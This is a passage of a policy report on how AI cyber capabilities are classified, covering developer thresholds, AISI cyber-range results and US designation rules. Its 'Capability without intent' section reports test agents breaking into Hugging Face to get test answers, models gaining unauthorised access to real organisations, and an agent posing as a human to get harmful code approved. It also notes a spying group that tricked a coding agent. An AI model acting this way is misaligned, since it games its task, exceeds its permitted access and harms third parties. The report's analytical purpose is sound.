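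Most developers' thresholds concern novices. The Frontier Model Forum found that company frameworks generally don't discuss how highly skilled, well-funded groups might use AI, although those groups may be able to do the most harm. The Forum also leaves open whether to count the combined effect of giving thousands of novices a little help, or only the help one attacker needs for one very large attack.

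Uplift depends on what else is available. Amazon's threshold counts only help "beyond other publicly available research or tools". When a rival releases a free model of equal ability, the uplift from Amazon's model falls, although its capability hasn't changed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre cited AISI's finding that models with openly published weights trail the frontier by four to six months. A class based on uplift could therefore drop within half a year of a model's release while the danger to hospitals and banks increased.

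### How well defended the target is

Breaking into an old server with known flaws is much easier than breaking into a network whose owner installs every update, restricts each account and encrypts internal traffic. Security specialists call such a network hardened. Several developers use this or a similar word in their thresholds, but the Frontier Model Forum found little agreement on what counts as good practice.

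"Hardened" can refer to two kinds of defence. Static defences, such as updates and access limits, are in place before the attack starts. Active defences are people or systems that notice an intruder and respond, for example by disconnecting a computer from the network. Static defences test whether a model can find a way through, while active ones also test its speed and stealth. Astra's evasion score suggests that its results against the two could differ considerably.

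Readers also can't infer much about the possible damage from a description of the target. A small law firm may have a better-defended network than a water company, and a model that can only attack weak targets could still do great harm if many important targets are weak.

### The wording of the thresholds

OpenAI's High and Critical levels combine these descriptions. The Frontier Model Forum reproduces the wording as it stood in January 2026. A model reaches the High level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and OpenAI names two ways to do so:

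- The model automates whole operations, from beginning to end, "against reasonably hardened targets".
- The model automates "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can use, and "operationally relevant" excludes flaws that would be of no use in a real attack.

The word "including" introduces the two, so other ways of removing a bottleneck could also count.

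The Critical level has two alternative conditions. One concerns zero-day exploits, which are working attacks on flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about or hasn't had time to fix. Its clauses are demanding:

- The model is "tool-augmented", so its harness counts.
- It can both identify and develop the exploits, and they must be "functional". A plausible description of a flaw is not enough.
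- The exploits cover "all severity levels", which includes the most serious.
- They work in "many hardened real world critical systems". Success against one system doesn't qualify.
- The model does all this "without human intervention".

The other condition concerns complete attacks:

- The model can "devise and execute" the attack, so a good plan alone is not enough.
- The strategy is "end-to-end" and "novel", which rules out following a known recipe.
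- The targets are "hardened", without the "reasonably" of the High level.
- A person supplies "only a high level desired goal" and no list of steps.

OpenAI kept almost the same wording when it applied the Critical level to Astra. It gave both conditions in its August announcement that it could not rule out the level and again in its September statement, but omitted "tool-augmented" both times. This probably makes little practical difference, because OpenAI also said that Astra meets the threshold "with the right tools and access".

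Google DeepMind's threshold, also as of January 2026, is very different. A model reaches "Cyber uplift level 1" if it gives "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". "High impact" excludes minor crime. "Additional" calls for a comparison with a world without the model. "Expected harm" is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. For one kind of attack it can be written as:

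expected harm = attempts × chance of success × average damage

Suppose attackers make 200 attempts a year, each with a 2% chance of success, and a successful attack causes $100 million in damage on average. The expected harm is $400 million a year. If a new model leads to 300 attempts and a 6% chance of success, the expected harm rises by $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion. A laboratory test mostly provides evidence about the chance of success, so evaluators must use knowledge of criminals and their victims to estimate the number of attempts and the damage. Uplift is "sufficient" when the resulting harm is severe, so the word doesn't set a separate threshold.

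The table compares these thresholds with those of two other developers.

| Threshold | What the model does | Part left to people | Target or harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High (operations) | Whole operations | Little or none | Reasonably hardened targets |
| OpenAI High (vulnerabilities) | Finds and exploits useful flaws | Little or none | Not specified |
| OpenAI Critical (exploits) | Develops zero-day exploits of every severity | None | Many hardened, critical systems |
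| OpenAI Critical (attacks) | Devises and carries out novel attacks | Setting the goal | Hardened targets |
| Google DeepMind, level 1 | Helps with high-impact attacks | Not specified | Severe additional harm |
| Amazon | Helps find valuable new flaws and automates their exploitation | A moderately skilled person takes part | Not specified |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Breaks into a corporate-scale network from end to end | Little or none | A network protected by best practice |

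The Frontier Model Forum found that most companies use two thresholds in some form. A model crosses the first when it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second when it can complete a whole attack without human help. Nearly every company also treats the discovery of zero-day exploits as a major step. Because "significantly" has no agreed meaning, two developers could adopt the first threshold and still classify the same model differently. The Forum developed these findings in discussions among its members, who are themselves subject to the thresholds.

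The Forum's table also includes a description from Anthropic, which covers destructive attacks, complex malware and intrusions that are hard to detect. The wording comes from a version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate, rather than as a formal threshold with required safeguards. Anthropic replaced that version on 24 February 2026, eleven days after the Forum's report appeared.

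### OpenAI's designations in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The model's system card, a document on its abilities and risks, described the decision as a precaution. OpenAI later assessed GPT-5.6 Sol at High, and it placed Astra at Critical on 1 September 2026.

OpenAI evaluated Astra using public and private benchmarks and expert assessments. It also found that Astra, the newer model, needed fewer tokens than Sol. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in mid-November, and OpenAI classifies it as Critical too, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

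These designations don't distinguish between models at the same level. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.6 Sol are both High, although they came out months apart during a period of rapid progress. The two Astra models are both Critical, the top level of OpenAI's scale, so it can't reflect any further increase. AISI's tests provide a finer measure.

### Single tasks and time horizons

AISI uses two kinds of test. In one, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a small target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes 95 such tasks in four tiers of difficulty, covering cryptography, attacks on websites and other fields. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed an average of 71.4% of the expert tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview passed 68.6%. GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model, passed 52.4%.

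AISI also converts results on cyber tasks into a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. A model with an 80% time horizon of two hours succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that would take an expert two hours. The model itself may take far less time than the expert, or more.

Time horizons are useful for measuring speed of progress. If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every d months, then after t months it is:

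H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that AISI revised the figure in February 2026 to 4.7 months for the 80% horizon, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Over a year, a one-hour horizon grows to about 2.8 hours at the slower rate and 5.9 hours at the faster one. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI said it was unclear whether they marked the start of a new, faster trend.

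The February estimate comes from runs limited to 2.5 million tokens, which makes results comparable between models but understates what an attacker who let a model run for longer could do. In AISI's later test on a hardened network, GPT-6.2 Astra used a median of 73.1 million tokens per run, about 29 times that limit. The time horizon also summarises performance on separate tasks, while a real operation requires a model to link many tasks together.

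### Simulated networks

AISI's other kind of test is the cyber range, a simulated computer network on which a model can attempt a complete operation. One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a small, weakly defended company network, and a successful attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10 attempts in its first published results.

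AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in development. It completed AISI's 32-step hack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The same checkpoint completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved, in 3 of 10 attempts. Both checkpoints had the same product name, so evaluators need to record which version they tested.

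When an attack has many steps, a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing it. If all 32 steps in The Last Ones were equally hard and a model had one try at each, it would have to succeed at 96.3% of steps to complete 30% of runs, since 0.963³² is about 0.3. To complete 60% of runs, it would have to succeed at 98.4% of steps. On these assumptions, the rate of completed attacks doubled because the failure rate per step fell from 3.7% to 1.6%. Models can retry, and some steps are much harder than others, but the calculation helps explain why results on ranges can jump after a long period of failure. Ten attempts are also too few to measure a success rate precisely.

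The two ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and there was no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI's next test had much stronger static defences.

| Range | Simulated network | Route planted by the designers | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small company, weakly defended | Yes | Mythos Preview 3 of 10, later checkpoint 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | Yes | Later Mythos Preview checkpoint 3 of 10 |
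| Zero Energy | Research company, hardened | No | GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed runs, GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* presented results from the institute's hardest range so far. Zero Energy simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and NCSC helped review its security. Diario TI reported that the reviewers found no complete route to the goal.

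The network has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software on each machine that automatically looks for threats. A model started with a connection to the network but no login details, and was told only to gain administrative control of the research section.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated technical fault cut another short. Help Net Security reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for the newer model, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older one. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test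 in five hours*.

Several features of the test made it easier than an attack on a real company:

- AISI had the models' cyber safeguards disabled. This is the right choice for measuring capability, but customers of the public versions would meet filters and monitoring.
- No people or AI systems were responding to the intrusion.
- AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects login details, because it worked badly in the simulation. The software also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
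- The network was small and had no cloud services, although most organisations now use them.
- A mistake in the network's set-up let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant to keep out of reach at the start.

In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI describing this last problem as a starting position of "assumed compromise". The next version will test models from outside and from inside the network separately.

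The test was also harder because the models had no internet access and couldn't look anything up. AISI thinks a better harness, a bigger budget or a human guide could also improve the results, which it treats as a minimum. AISI did not measure uplift, so Zero Energy provides no direct evidence on how much Astra would help a human attacker.

AISI's researchers concluded that the findings support OpenAI's Critical designation for both models, according to News' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). The relevant condition is the one on complete attacks, and the evidence is stronger for some of its clauses than for others:

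- "Novel" has the best support. Nobody had planted a route, and AISI saw the models form hypotheses, design experiments and build their own tools, which it had not seen on earlier ranges.
- "Only a high level desired goal" has good support, although gaining control of one section of a network is a narrower goal than a real attacker might set.
- "Hardened targets" has partial support. The static defences were strong, but there were no active defenders and only one network.
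- "End-to-end" has the weakest support, because the set-up mistake spared the models much of the work of getting in.

Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not find that it could successfully attack "fully hardened" ones. OpenAI's threshold requires "hardened" targets, so Irregular's finding and OpenAI's designation of Astra can both be correct if "fully hardened" is a higher standard. Without a shared definition, an outsider can't tell whether the two organisations disagree about what Astra can do or only about what "hardened" means.

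In a post quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, and he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies on their own.

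### Rating the model with its harness

The Cyber Weapon Index is a scheme from Booz Allen Hamilton, an American consultancy that does cyber work for the US government. Its main claim is that evaluators must rate a model and its harness together. The index doesn't bind any developer or government. Because Booz Allen sells services in the field it rates, the claim about harnesses needs support from other evidence.

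A model's results in cyber evaluations depend partly on the tools and token limit evaluators give it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that evaluators give models hacking tools and other software to bring out their full ability, and that results from different developers are hard to compare because there is no standard set. AISI expects a better harness to improve results on Zero Energy. A harness that stopped at 2.5 million tokens would have ended GPT-6.2 Astra's median run about 3% of the way through.

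A joint rating is the right one for a finished product, because customers get the model and harness together. It is less useful for deciding how well to guard the weights. For Heron, the imaginary model from the first section, a joint rating of the chat product would be 1, although the same weights reach level 3 with a stronger harness. The level for the weights should be the highest that any combination reaches:

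level of weights = maximum, over all harnesses, of the level of model and harness together

Evaluators can't test every harness, so the highest level they find is a lower limit on what the model can do. A joint rating of a model and its harness also goes out of date when someone improves the harness.

Testing several harnesses need not cost much once a range exists. Running six models ten times with each of five harnesses would take 300 runs, or about $50,000 in tokens at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run. The main expense is building a range that the best models can't solve immediately. A practical form of Booz Allen's rule would be to publish each result with the exact harness, budget and number of attempts, and to classify the weights at the highest level found.

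### Capability without intent

All the thresholds above could apply to a model that attacks only when a user directs it to. An attack can also happen without a malicious user, as one did in July 2026 during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability. The test used agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps. They were based on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an undisclosed model that OpenAI later took offline. The agents exploited flaws in their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI said that Astra was not involved.

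According to The Indian Express's summary of OpenAI's account, the agents retrieved answers to the test from Hugging Face in an unintended way. Their task was legitimate, but they broke into another company's systems to do well at it.

OpenAI had rated Sol High, a level below Critical, and the attack still succeeded. A threat model that always begins with a criminal or a hostile state would not cover this path to harm.

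The incident is weaker evidence about how models behave in ordinary use, because the agents were taking part in a hacking exercise and OpenAI had given them broader capabilities than usual. An agent that drafts letters for a bank has much less reason to look for software flaws, though it might have the same ability.

Other organisations soon reported similar events. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cyber test runs and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. That is about one run in 47,000, but the rate depends as much on the tests as on the models. Anthropic attributed the cases to test environments that wrongly allowed internet access, and models in properly closed environments had no opportunity to do the same.

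AISI had its own incident while comparing two cyber ranges, an exercise it describes as 122 runs with seven models. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent created false online identities to pose as a human and asked a person to approve running harmful code on a live website. The UK's AI minister said that the actions failed and that AISI stopped them quickly.

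These incidents mean that a cyber classification has to inform decisions inside the laboratory as well as decisions about customers. A model can do damage during the tests that will determine its level, so evaluators need a provisional estimate of its capability before they start. AISI had allowed its agents internet access to give them the tools a real attacker would have. After the incident, it paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most testing could resume, with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring of each run. AISI then ran all its Zero Energy tests with the internet off, which made them safer but less like a real attack.

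## Describing uses that states treat as sensitive

Governments treat an AI system as sensitive for four reasons: what the model can do, what someone uses it for, which country the user comes from, and who controls the system. Official documents often mix these reasons, so a classification has to state which one it rates.

| Sense | What the classifier checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Whether the model can do something that states guard, such as spying, designing weapons or breaking codes | The US designation "covered frontier model" |
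| Use | What the customer does with the model | The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon |
| Nationality | Which country the user is a citizen of | The US Commerce Department's order on Anthropic's models |
| Owner | Whether a company or a state controls the system | The division between "low" and "high" AGI |

A single system can be sensitive in some respects and not in others. If a French nurse in Ohio plans her ward's shifts with a commercial model that is excellent at hacking, the model's capability and the user's nationality are sensitive, but the use and the owner are not. If an American officer chooses bombing targets with a weak model that the army built itself, the use and the owner are sensitive, but the model's capability and the user's nationality are not.

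### Covered frontier models

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 creates a class based on one kind of capability, cyber operations. It gives the work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The NSA spies on foreign communications and protects the government's own, while CISA defends civilian networks.

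These agencies had 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

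- ask whether a model still under development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners, whose early access is meant to help protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October and to everyone else on 1 November, the government's access would begin on 1 September at the earliest. The period is "up to" 30 days, so two days would also comply with the order. Section 3 doesn't create any power to license models or block their release, and it doesn't require the developer to act on what the testers find.

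Thirty days may be too short for a thorough assessment. GPT-6 Astra's median run on the UK's hardest cyber range took 42.6 hours, so testers could fit in only about 16 such runs one after another. Running them in parallel would remove that limit, but people would still have to study the results. Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), noted in Rosen and O'Brien's *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* that outside evaluators had already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time that developers gave them.

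Voluntary access predated the executive order. On 5 May, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, the agreements allow testing before release and in classified settings, and developers may supply models with reduced safeguards. The executive order added a formal class and gave the NSA the main role in deciding which models belong in it.

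### What the government has made public

The order does not define a covered frontier model beyond referring to a classified threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, pointed out this gap in July, along with the lack of detail on funding and on which organisations would do the technical work.

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that an official confirmed in early August that the framework was final but gave no details. The White House discussed it with leading developers on 4 August, and that day Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that officials had no plans to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) reported that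 the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement, but Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House had announced no agreements.

The public still did not know which models the framework covered, where the threshold lay or who the trusted partners were. Later statements added little:

- At the end of August, the NSA's deputy director did not name the participating companies, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported.
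- On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed that the government had still not released the document.
- On 13 October the framework remained unpublished. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, added that outsiders did not know whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments.

Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* cites a Politico report, based on unnamed sources, that the vetting would cover only the top American products and exempt cheaper AI software. If that is right, review would depend on price or market position as well as capability, and a cheap model that is good at hacking could escape it.

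The secrecy affects some organisations more than others. A large developer can ask the NSA whether its next model qualifies. A smaller developer may not know what to prepare for, because only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework, according to Fortune's source. A hospital that wants early access to a covered model has no published criteria to meet. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) put the number of approved organisations at roughly 100 in August.

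De Mooy, an AI policy consultant, also cited reports that the administration had told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model assessments. But CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute released a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on 23 July. Foreign models may be easier to discuss in public than American ones, though one assessment is not enough to show that this is a policy.

### Objections to the designation process

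The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. If the standard is wrong, nobody outside the process can notice. Rosen and O'Brien read the order slightly differently, as having several agencies set the threshold and the director apply it. The wording allows both readings because "such a determination" follows a clause about the threshold, not about a particular model. On either reading, the whole process happens inside the government.

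The Federation proposes adding assessors from Federally Funded Research and Development Centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centers do long-term research for government agencies, already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal officials would still make the final decision. The assessors would provide a second technical opinion, but the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, would designate them, so they would be less independent of the NSA, whose standard they would be checking, than of the developers.

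Bearman objects that a cyber-only trigger leaves the government unable to see other dangers. He wants chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities to count towards designation, along with the ability to speed up AI research. Plover, the imaginary model from an earlier section, has the lowest cyber rating and the highest rating for AI research. Under a cyber-only trigger, it would not be a covered frontier model however quickly it helped its developer build successors. CAISI's agreements reduce this problem because they cover national-security risks more generally, but they don't lead to a designation.

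The framework also has a gap for models that a company keeps for itself. Joe O'Brien of IAPS points out that developers use their most capable models internally first and may never release some of them. Under the framework, a developer can ask about a model under development, but the access period is counted back from a planned release to partners, so there is no date to count from if no release is planned. O'Brien wants the NSA to include such models in its benchmarking whether or not the developer plans to release them.

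The Congressional Research Service raises the separate risk that a central government store of confidential details about the most capable models would be an attractive target for spies.

### The case for secrecy

A published benchmark for hacking would reveal which attacks the NSA considers important and perhaps which ones it can carry out. A developer that knew the exact tests could also train a model to score just below the threshold without making it any safer.

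Semafor's columnist argues that the main purpose of the framework is to give the US government a head start on new capabilities. Early access could help with attack and defence, and a government would want to keep what it learned private either way. He compares AI to aviation in the 1920s, when nobody knew how to make flying safe, and suggests that the government has few proven safety methods to hide. But he accepts that secret tests inspire little confidence, and notes that regulators don't approve medicines or cars this way.

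The head start is a weaker reason to let the NSA be the only judge. An agency that gains useful attack methods from each covered model has an interest in the outcome apart from safety.

De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay classified but wants the government to publish the rest. Export-control officials have done this for decades. They published the encryption key lengths and processor speeds that triggered the rules, so companies could work out their obligations, but kept their assessment methods secret. For AI, the public part could be a list of capabilities, such as completing a network attack without human help. Developers would then know what kind of model qualified without knowing which tests the NSA would use.

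She also wants each review to have a fixed time limit, with release as the default when it expires, and to include written reasons and a right of appeal. In her view, the rollout of GPT-5.6 showed why these details matter. OpenAI limited access for two weeks, but no public rule specified when the review period had started or what would justify an extension.

### Code-breaking

States have guarded code-breaking for longer than almost any other technical capability. On 2 December 2026, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement on AI and cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. They called AI "super intelligence", as Executive Order 14434 requires. American companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptography currently in use", but the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

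Both parts of that assessment can be true. Cryptographers measure the strength of an encryption method by the number of steps an attacker needs to break it. Suppose a method needs 2^128 steps and a model finds a shortcut that needs only 2^100. The shortcut makes the attack about 270 million times faster, but on a machine that performs 10^18 steps a second, the attack would still take about 40,000 years.

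The NSA used stronger language in separate advice to operators of classified and military networks, calling the AI discoveries and quantum computing together a "significant threat" (CBS News, *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*). The agency told operators to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist both ordinary and quantum computers, and to isolate any system they could not fix at once. It also told them to remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that websites use widely (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

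Classified networks need more caution because the information on them has to stay secret for a long time. Spies can copy encrypted messages now and decrypt them when a method becomes available. A message that has to stay secret for 25 years is therefore already at risk if an attack will become practical in 20.

Anthropic had announced two days earlier that it had found a method quantum computers could use against some post-quantum encryption. Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* quotes the company's disclaimer that the results have no practical consequences for today's security systems. The experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) found no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to adopt new encryption methods quickly.

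Code-breaking doesn't fit well in a class that controls access to a model. A hacker needs the model for each new target, so a developer can limit the damage by closing an account. But a mathematical shortcut for breaking codes works without the model that found it, and anyone who steals a description of it can use it. The developer therefore has to protect the model's results as well as its weights, starting when its own researchers first use the model. Because the NSA's threshold is secret, outsiders can't tell whether a model that is very good at cryptography but poor at breaking into networks would count as a covered frontier model.

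### Military use and the Anthropic dispute

The same person can use a model for both routine and sensitive tasks. A military analyst might use Heron, the imaginary model from the first section, to translate a letter and then to rank targets for an air strike, and only the ranking could directly lead to someone's death.

Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed in 2026 over the conditions for military use of the company's models. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* reported that War Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a "supply chain risk" because it demanded safeguards, and that several lawsuits followed. "Safeguards" could mean a contractual ban on some uses, a requirement for human approval or a filter inside the model. Because these restrictions are very different, anyone classifying the disputed uses needs the contract terms and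 court filings.

The dispute raises the question of who should classify military uses. A developer knows where its model tends to fail and can refuse to supply it for tasks that need more reliability than the model has. A government can answer that elected officials and the law should set the limits on military action, and that a supplier shouldn't be able to withdraw a tool during an operation.

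A presidential memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, sets out the administration's general policy. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs national-security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. The systems they adopt must be reliable and controllable and must comply with the law and government policy. A supplier's own conditions might be stricter, and the standard does not settle which should prevail.

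Rules about use are hard to enforce. A request to count the vehicles in a set of photographs could come from a traffic planner or from someone choosing a target, and the model may be unable to distinguish the two. On a classified network, the developer may not be able to see the requests at all. Enforcement then depends on the customer's records and on whether the customer lets anyone inspect them.

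Hegseth's label, "supply chain risk", shows how the senses can be confused. It describes a company, although the disagreement was about conditions of use. A buyer who saw only the label might conclude that Anthropic's models were insecure, a separate claim that would need its own evidence.

### Nationality and the Commerce order

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a preprint by two University of Surrey researchers, explains that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled the models for everyone. De Mooy says the shutdown lasted nineteen days.

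The Congressional Research Service describes the same episode as the administration "requiring Anthropic to suspend access" to a model. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the government required licences, and the company chose to suspend access worldwide because it had no other practical way to comply. The difference matters when designing similar rules, because a developer that already checked its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans.

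Such checks would have to be extremely accurate. If a service had 3 million foreign users and its check wrongly accepted 1% of them, the company would still be serving 30,000 people without the required licences.

The order combined two senses of "sensitive". Woodward and Rogoyski report that it was apparently issued because the models could find serious software flaws, but the restriction depended on who the user was. How a rule combines its conditions greatly affects how many people it covers. If a company has 1,000 accounts, of which 100 are foreign, 50 use its strongest hacking model, and 5 do both, a rule that requires both conditions covers 5 accounts, while a rule that requires either one covers 145.

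Some evidence supports concern about foreign users. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski put the agent's share of the tactical work at 80% to 90% and report a small number of successful break-ins. The group had tricked the model into treating the work as defensive testing.

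A nationality rule might not have stopped them, because spies who can deceive a model can also lie about their identity or use someone else's account. The rule also would not restrict American criminals. Foreign attackers could instead use Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download. By July, it had completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts.

Honest users are easier to exclude than dishonest ones. Businesses and government bodies in allied countries, including those that might have used the models to find flaws in their own systems, lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that allied countries negotiate guaranteed access in advance. They also stress that most successful break-ins still exploit basic weaknesses, such as missing updates, which organisations can fix without a frontier model.

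The Commerce order also makes the voluntary framework look less voluntary. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 rules out a licensing requirement under that section but does not limit the government's export-control powers, which Commerce used in the same month. A developer deciding whether to give the NSA early access knows the government has another way to restrict its model. De Mooy suspects that developers cooperate because they expect resisting to be worse for them.

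### Low and high AGI

The fourth sense concerns who controls a system and for what purpose. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025), a single-author preprint, divides AGI into a public-facing "low" kind and a state-grade "high" kind. The terms come from international relations, where "high politics" means national survival and security, and "low politics" means matters such as trade and technical standards. They don't describe how capable a system is.

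Low AGI is a commercial product that its developer builds for many purposes and updates to suit the market, while answering to regulators and customers. High AGI is a tool of state power. Its builders answer to a chain of command that operates in secret, and they want the system to be secure and predictable in specific missions.

Max draws on a study of relations between the European Union and Russia, in which trade and energy cooperation continued while security relations collapsed. He expects a similar split in AI, with companies and researchers cooperating on technical standards while states compete over military systems. Ideas would still pass from the technical side to the military side, because states can copy methods and hire researchers, but the trust built through technical cooperation would not carry over.

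Claude was once the only AI tool the Pentagon allowed in classified settings, according to the Washington Examiner. By May 2026, seven other firms had signed agreements allowing their models in classified systems: SpaceX, OpenAI, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Google.

| Feature | Low AGI | High AGI | Commercial model on a classified network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Profit and convenience | State power | Both, for different customers |
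| Design | General and open-ended | Closed and predictable | A general model inside a restricted system |
| Accountability | To regulators and the public | To a chain of command | Depends on who is using it |
| Pace | Market releases | Missions and threats | The company updates the model, and the military decides when to use it |

The design row is the weakest part of the taxonomy. Max expects the two kinds to have different architectures, but the same general-purpose model can serve both markets. The military version may have its own harness, filters or extra training, so the complete systems could still differ as he describes.

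Executive Order 14409 is another difficult case because the state wants some ordinary customers to have the models it considers most sensitive. A covered frontier model has enough cyber capability for the NSA to single it out, which sounds like high AGI. But section 2 directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such models where appropriate.

The taxonomy is better at describing political decisions. Max argues that commercial technology usually becomes a security concern through deliberate acts such as export controls, and the Commerce order made a product on general sale a matter of national security in this way. Officials lifted or eased that treatment within weeks, which on Max's account they could do without any change to the model itself.

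"Low" and "high" are therefore more useful as labels for a deployment than for a model. But a deployment may involve one company that trains the weights, a contractor that runs the computers and a military unit that gives the instructions. A classifier should record all three, because the owner may be hard to identify.

### Dual-use

"Dual-use" technology has both civilian and military applications. The Congressional Research Service compares covered frontier models with the sensors, lasers and aircraft electronics listed under the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which states coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods.

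The comparison with export controls helps in two ways. First, officials can treat a product as potentially dangerous without assuming that its maker or buyer has bad intentions, which suits a model that can both repair software and attack it. Second, they assess the product, its destination, the buyer and the intended use separately. A regulator can therefore allow a powerful model in one case and refuse it in another, instead of giving it a single label.

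The category "dual-use" excludes almost nothing. Any general-purpose model can help an army write letters or plan deliveries, so the term doesn't distinguish Heron from GPT-6 Astra. The line between civilian and military use also differs from the line between defence and attack. A civilian criminal and a military defender may both ask a model to find flaws in the same program, and a government would want to allow only the defender's request.

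Max also objects that the concept assumes a technology has a legitimate main purpose and that harm comes from a secondary, unintended use. That assumption fails for a system that a state commissions for spying or war, because the sensitive use is the intended one.

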